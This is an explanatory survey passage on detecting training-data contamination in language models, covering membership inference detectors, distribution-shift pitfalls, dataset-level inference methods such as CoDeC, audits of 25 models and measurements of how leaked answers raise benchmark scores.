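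### When a detector sorts topics or dates

The tests so far used seen and unseen texts from the same domain. Fu and colleagues also paired seen texts from one domain with unseen texts from another. This creates a distribution shift, meaning that the two sets differ systematically in kind, topic or date, as well as in whether the model trained on them.

Code is much easier to predict than ordinary web pages. These are Pythia-6.9B's average perplexities over the first 200 tokens for GitHub and for Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that consists of general web pages:

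| | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| **GitHub** | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| **Pile-CC** | 13.7 | 14.3 |

Suppose a detector labels every text with a perplexity below 7 as seen in training. It will flag most of the code and few of the web pages, whatever the model trained on. If the seen texts happen to be code and the unseen texts web pages, the detector looks excellent. If it is the other way around, its AUC falls far below 50%, although neither the model nor the detector has changed. Fu et al. found the same pattern with Min 25%, Mem 25 and Entropy 25.

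Splitting seen and unseen texts by date, as Shi and colleagues did for WikiMIA, can distort a detector's test much as comparing code with web pages would. To measure this effect, Duan and colleagues kept the seen Wikipedia articles from the Pile but replaced the unseen ones with articles from August 2023 onward. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC rose from 57.9% to 79.6% for the reference-model attack and from 51.6% to 68.0% for plain perplexity. The newer articles contained new names and topics and shared fewer phrases with the training data.

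Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and tested "blind" attacks, which don't use the model at all. For WikiMIA, one such attack looked for dates in each text and labeled the text as seen if none was 2023 or later. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the seen texts, while the best published attack with access to a model caught 43.2%. A simple classifier based on which words appear in a text caught 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets examined, though by less than one percentage point on three of them.

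The word classifier had an advantage because it learned from examples labelled as seen or unseen, which detectors such as Min-K% do not get. The date rule needed no such examples and still beat the detectors. A high score on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that an attack detects training, since someone can get the same score without a model. These comparisons do not prove, however, that the published attacks got no information from the models.

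Narrowing the gap in dates helps but may not remove the problem. Das and colleagues recount that Meeus and colleagues noticed the problem in their own collection of arXiv papers and built a new one, with seen papers from February 2023 and unseen papers from March 2023. On the new collection, the best attack by Meeus and colleagues caught only 2.5% of the seen papers at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a blind attack using a short list of words caught 2.7%. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain its name or a label used for submissions to a computer vision conference that month.

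Filtering can create a shift even without a difference in dates. Unseen texts often share phrases with the training data, so Duan and colleagues dropped every unseen text in which more than 20% of the seven-word runs also occurred in the training data. The plain perplexity attack's score then rose from 67.8% to 87.8% on GitHub code and from 50.6% to 78.0% on biomedical papers. It rose because the remaining unseen texts were less like the training texts, not because the attack had become better at recognizing them.

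Filtering may also explain why results on GitHub code differ. For Pythia-6.9B, Fu and colleagues report an AUC of 50.8% for plain perplexity, while Ke and colleagues report 82.0%. Duan and colleagues report 67.2% for a version of the model trained on the Pile without its duplicates. All three teams took code from the Pile's training and test sets. Duan and colleagues removed some overlapping text from the test set even before applying the stricter filter, a step that Fu and colleagues do not mention. None of the three papers establishes the cause of the difference, but a detector whose result depends this much on how researchers choose the unseen files is a poor basis for an accusation of contamination.

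### Does a failed detector mean that the model remembers nothing?

Because the results were near 50%, Fu and colleagues suspect that during pretraining models mostly learn "underlying data distributions, instead of memorizing specific instances". A model would then learn what legal opinions or web pages are generally like but retain little of any particular one. This may be largely true, but the AUCs cannot establish it.

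The main difficulty is that perplexity depends on both exposure and how hard a text is to predict, and difficulty varies far more. Suppose that training on a Pile-CC page always lowered its perplexity by 0.6. Perplexities on Pile-CC have a standard deviation of about 10, so this drop would be tiny beside the ordinary differences between pages. If perplexities followed a bell curve, the AUC would be about 52%. Pythia-6.9B's average perplexities for seen and unseen Pile-CC pages differ by 0.6, and its AUC for PPL_200 is 52.1%. That result is equally compatible with training having no effect on a page's perplexity.

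An average can also hide a few strongly memorized texts. If a model had memorized 2% of the seen texts perfectly and none of the rest, the AUC would be 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51%, well within the range of chance. The memorized texts could be the ones that matter for contamination, because copies of popular benchmark questions circulate widely. Many researchers therefore also report how many seen texts an attack catches at a very low false-alarm rate, but Fu and colleagues do not.

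A better test cancels out the difficulty of each text, and Hayes and Shumailov ran one with an attack called LiRA. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a fixed pool of web texts. For each text, about 64 models were trained on it and about 64 were not, which gave two sets of losses for the same text. The attack checks which set the target model's loss resembles more. Because the halves are random, there is also no distribution shift.

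For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had passed through their training data once, the attack's AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%. The pools held millions of texts, so chance cannot explain these results. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, and the AUC for the 1-billion-parameter model was only 55.3%. Repeated passes through the data clearly raised the AUC. It was 62.0% for a 44-million-parameter model after one pass, and 74.4% for the same kind of model after two passes through half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, it was 79.7% after ten passes.

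A single text can therefore leave a measurable trace in a pretrained model, even if the model trained on it only once, and weaker detectors can miss that trace. The experiment does not show how large the trace is in models with many billions of parameters. LiRA is also not dependable for a single text, because its classification of many texts could change when Hayes and Shumailov repeated training with the data in a different order. Combining weak signals from a whole dataset may be more promising.

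The traces were also much weaker than verbatim memory. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to have been seen by the 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Yet the team could not get the model to reproduce any of them in a realistic number of attempts. Even for the easiest text, it would take more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens from the first 50. So A4 can fail for a text that detectably affected the model.

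Changing a few words can also hide evidence that a model was trained on a text. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. They set the perplexity threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary unseen texts, but it flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The substitutions made the training texts harder to predict, so the detector flagged them less often than texts the model had never seen.

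Fu and colleagues point out that a model could learn a benchmark's general patterns from its training data without keeping any trace of individual questions. Its score could then be too high without any of these detectors flagging it.

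## Tests with planted contamination and audits of whole benchmarks

Fu and colleagues tested A6 only indirectly, through token probabilities. A6 is the assumption that a model's answers vary less on texts it has seen. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Omer Sela directly tested CDD, the detector that samples 50 answers to a question and checks whether any nearly match the model's greedy answer. Sela planted the test items in the training data and so knew which ones the models had seen.

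### Planted test items

Sela fine-tuned Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on items from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. For GSM8K, the training set held 300 ordinary examples plus one, five or ten copies of 100 others, and a further 100 examples stayed unseen. The lightest fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, here less than 0.2% of the model's size. The heaviest adjusted every parameter. These are the shares of GSM8K questions that each detector classified correctly for the largest model, where guessing gives 50%:

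| | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light fine-tuning, 1 copy** | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| **Light fine-tuning, 10 copies** | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| **Full fine-tuning, 1 copy** | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **Full fine-tuning, 5 copies** | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| **Full fine-tuning, 10 copies** | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Across all three benchmarks, CDD exceeded 55% in seven of 27 conditions on this model, perplexity in 26 and Min-K% in 25. Sela tuned the thresholds for the best result, so a detector could exceed 55% by luck. Luck does not explain the larger gaps, because when Sela repeated the test on nine random divisions of GSM8K, with light fine-tuning and ten copies, perplexity averaged 76% and CDD 50%.

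In one planted question, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more. After light fine-tuning on ten copies, the model's greedy answer was 42 and a randomly sampled one was 38. It had learned the layout of GSM8K solutions but not this solution, so its answers still varied and CDD did not detect the contamination. The fully fine-tuned model wrote out the official solution, ending in 29, both times.

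A6 therefore fails in one direction, because a model can train on a question repeatedly and still vary its answers. This evidence is more direct than what Fu and colleagues had, and it makes a negative result from CDD nearly worthless for models like these. It is not evidence that CDD raises false alarms.

The results may not carry over to larger models. Dong and colleagues had reported good results for CDD on models of about 7 billion parameters. Sela suggests that the difference depends on how many parameters fine-tuning adjusts, since light LoRA adjusts about 4 million in a 7-billion-parameter model but fewer than 0.8 million in his models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with ten copies of the GSM8K items, CDD stayed at 50% when Sela adjusted all 162 million parameters of the middle model, yet reached 92% when he adjusted only 25 million in the largest.

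Perplexity's success in Sela's test doesn't show that it can detect contamination from pretraining. Sela trained the models for at least three passes over a few hundred examples, whereas a question leaked into pretraining data is one short text among billions. Fu and colleagues found the same contrast between fine-tuning and pretraining.

### Why pooling many texts helps

If single pretraining texts leave only a faint trace, a detector can combine the traces from many texts. Suppose its AUC on single texts is 51% and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. Averaging the scores of n independent texts keeps the gap between seen and unseen and shrinks the random spread by a factor of √n. The AUC for sets of n texts is then

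AUC_n = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.51))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 60% for sets of 100 texts, 71% for 500 and 87% for 2,000. If the AUC on single texts is exactly 50%, pooling achieves nothing.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how detection on Pythia-6.9B changed with the amount of text tested. For arXiv papers, the AUC was 50% for single sentences, 70% for whole papers and 94% for sets of 500 papers. Sets of 500 from other parts of the Pile gave much lower AUCs, with 55% for legal opinions and 50% for GitHub code. Hacker News posts averaged 71%, but the result varied by tens of points between runs. Fine-tuning data was again far easier to detect. On a model that Puerto and others had fine-tuned on question-answering datasets for an earlier study, sets of 20 questions gave an AUC of 99%.

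However, pooling also magnifies every systematic difference between two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to training. A slight difference in difficulty would hardly affect the result for a single text, but it can determine the result when a thousand texts are pooled.

### Three detectors for whole datasets

**LLM Dataset Inference**, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs a suspect set and a validation set. The model must not have seen the validation set, and both sets must come from the same distribution. The procedure has four steps:

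1. Divide each set into halves A and B.
2. Compute many membership scores for every text, such as perplexity, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models. The original method uses 52.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear formula h that combines the scores so that suspect texts come out low and validation texts high.
4. On the B halves, test whether the suspect texts really do come out lower.

The last step is a one-sided t-test, based on

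t = (average h of validation texts − average h of suspect texts) / (standard error of the difference)

A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection. Even when every assumption holds, this threshold allows a false alarm in one in ten cases.

**Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for auditors who have no suitable validation set. It cuts the suspect documents into snippets, trains a separate language model on half of them, and uses that model to write new endings for the other half. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the validation set. Because generated text may be recognizable as such, the method trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the audited model. If the second does significantly better, the method attributes the improvement to the audited model having trained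 on the suspect documents. That may be wrong, because a language model's probabilities might help distinguish human from generated text even if the model trained on neither.

**CoDeC** (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no validation set at all. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed it after Fu and colleagues' review, and its assumption is not among their eight. CoDeC measures how well the model predicts an item x on its own and then with another item c from the same dataset placed before it:

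Δ(x) = average log P(tokens of x, given c) − average log P(tokens of x)

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that the extra item made prediction worse. If prediction gets worse for 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. A second word problem helps a model that wasn't trained on GSM8K because it shows the style and format. A model that was trained on GSM8K has already learned these, and the second problem may interfere with what it memorized. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as unclear.

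### An audit of 25 models

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran these three detectors on 25 models whose exposure they took as known. Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct, counting CoDeC's unclear results as failures. The last row below shows how well always answering "not trained on" would have done on the same cases as Dataset Inference and CoDeC.

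| | Pythia, parts of the Pile | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset Inference** | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| **Post-Hoc** | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not run | 25 of 47 |
| **CoDeC** | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |
| **Always "no"** | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 96 of 144 |

A rule that always answers "no" would have been right in 220 of the 335 cases, more often than the three detectors together, yet it is useless because it never finds contamination. When most of the correct answers are "no", an overall accuracy of 60% is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

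Dataset Inference did well on the Pile, where training and test texts come from the same distribution. Its only errors there were on general web pages, where it failed to detect the training split for any of the four Pythia models. Fu and colleagues had also found almost no signal in those pages.

The training mixture for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test split as the validation set, and they suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. Because Dataset Inference pools results across texts, a small difference is enough to trigger it with a thousand texts on each side. Zarzecki and colleagues do not report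 searching OLMo 2's pretraining text for stray copies of the MMLU and DROP questions, so some of those alarms may have been partly correct.

Dataset Inference flagged the training split of the alignment data for all 11 Polish models, but only three had trained on it. Developers use alignment data late in training to shape a model's behavior, and five of the other eight were base models, which had not yet gone through that stage. The method also missed contamination, failing to flag the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for any of the seven medical models.

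On OLMo 2, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave 13 correct verdicts out of 15, but 12 of the 13 were "no", and it detected the GSM8K training split in only one of the three models. (Zarzecki and colleagues report 13 of 18, which includes three runs for which the GSM8K test split was too small.) With 2,000 texts per set, the generator was too weak to produce convincing endings. The text-only classifier could tell real Pile endings from generated ones with an AUC of 79% to 90%, which left little for the membership scores to add. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, that AUC fell to between 51% and 57%, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The method can work, but it needs far more text than most benchmarks contain.

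CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile it was given, whether or not the model had trained on it. For general web pages, the training split scored 86% to 88% and the test split 84% to 86%. On OLMo 2, scores depended more on model size than on whether the model had trained on the data. The GSM8K training split scored 86% on the smallest model, 56% on the middle one and 17% on the largest, although all three had trained on it.

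### Familiar kinds of text and particular splits

Zawalski and colleagues compared whole datasets rather than single texts, and their results seem at first to conflict with these. They reported an AUC of 99.9% for CoDeC across 13 models, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss.

The two studies tested different abilities. Zawalski and colleagues' seen datasets were parts of the models' training collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Their unseen datasets were later benchmarks, books newly added to the online library Project Gutenberg, recent news and private documents, including a system log from their own computer. The seen and unseen datasets differed in kind and date, a weakness shared by tests such as WikiMIA, so a detector could score well just by recognizing which kinds of text were familiar to the model. In Zarzecki and colleagues' study, a detector had to distinguish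 two splits of one dataset, which contain the same, equally familiar kind of text.

Zawalski and colleagues define contamination as training on a dataset "or similar data", and they warn that a high score does not prove the dataset itself was in the training data. Under their definition, the high score for the Pile's test split is correct. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also produced high scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen.

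CoDeC does sometimes give a benchmark's training and test splits very different scores. It scored one Qwen 2.5 model at 100% on GSM8K's training split and 27% on its test split. Alibaba, the model's developer, had deliberately trained on the training split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The audit shows, however, that the absence of such a difference proves little.

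Developers often train on a benchmark's training split openly and legitimately. When they do, a high CoDeC score is no evidence that they also used the test questions. It may still be a reason to treat the benchmark result with caution, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark raised accuracy on the other half.

### Detection through a commercial service

All three methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted CoDeC's idea to models that return only text. They give the model the beginning of a document and check whether it produces the correct next token, first without and then with three similar documents placed before it. They do this at no more than 16 positions per document, choosing places where the preceding words also occur in the added documents.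 The score is

S = (right answers that became wrong) / (all answers that changed between right and wrong)

A high S means that context tended to hurt, which suggests exposure. Auditing a dataset of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

Across 11 open models, the average AUC was 95.2% for whole datasets and 78.0% for single documents. CoDeC's AUC for whole datasets was close, at 96.1% on the same data. Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so differences in date may again have raised the scores. A classifier that used only the texts, without querying the models, reached 71.8%.

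Lau and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They collected 16 datasets newer than the Pile, chose at random which ones to use for fine-tuning, and produced 56 fine-tuned models. Their method still reached 85.8% and CoDeC 95.1%, while a score based on the compression program zlib fell from 75.9% on the original data to 55.0%. The first two methods therefore do respond to training. But fine-tuning leaves stronger traces than pretraining, and the task was again to tell whole datasets apart, not the splits of one dataset.

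The method did not work on the commercial models Lau and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. Without the added documents, about 93% of replies were written as an assistant's response instead of continuing the text, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. The scores mostly reflected when the models stopped behaving like assistants. Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on a set of 500 MATH problems because of three changed answers in a single document. Lau and colleagues do not count any of the Claude results as evidence of contamination.

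Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but their scores for likely training data stayed close to those for material from 2026. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 0.42 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile and 0.52 on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. One likely reason is that strong models predict familiar text correctly with or without help, so few predictions change and the score depends on a handful of positions. If so, the method will get weaker as models improve. The method also requires the user to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

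### How much exposure raises a score

Correctly detecting contamination doesn't show how much it affected the benchmark score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured that effect directly on 2,048 new programming tasks in SQL and Python. Each task offers four options, and nothing in the task reveals which is correct, so a model can know the answer only from training.

Singh split the tasks in each language into two halves and fine-tuned two copies of each model per language, one on the answers to each half. For every task, one copy had therefore been trained on the answer and the other had not, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, training on the answers raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, but changing the names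 and structure of the underlying data reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

These gains are modest given that the training data contained each answer 64 times, in two formats. They cannot be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, where a model can also solve questions by ability and a leaked solution may teach it a method. The effect also varied without an obvious pattern, and was larger for Gemma on SQL and for Mistral on Python. An auditor who shows that a model trained on a benchmark would still need a separate experiment to determine how many points to subtract from its score.
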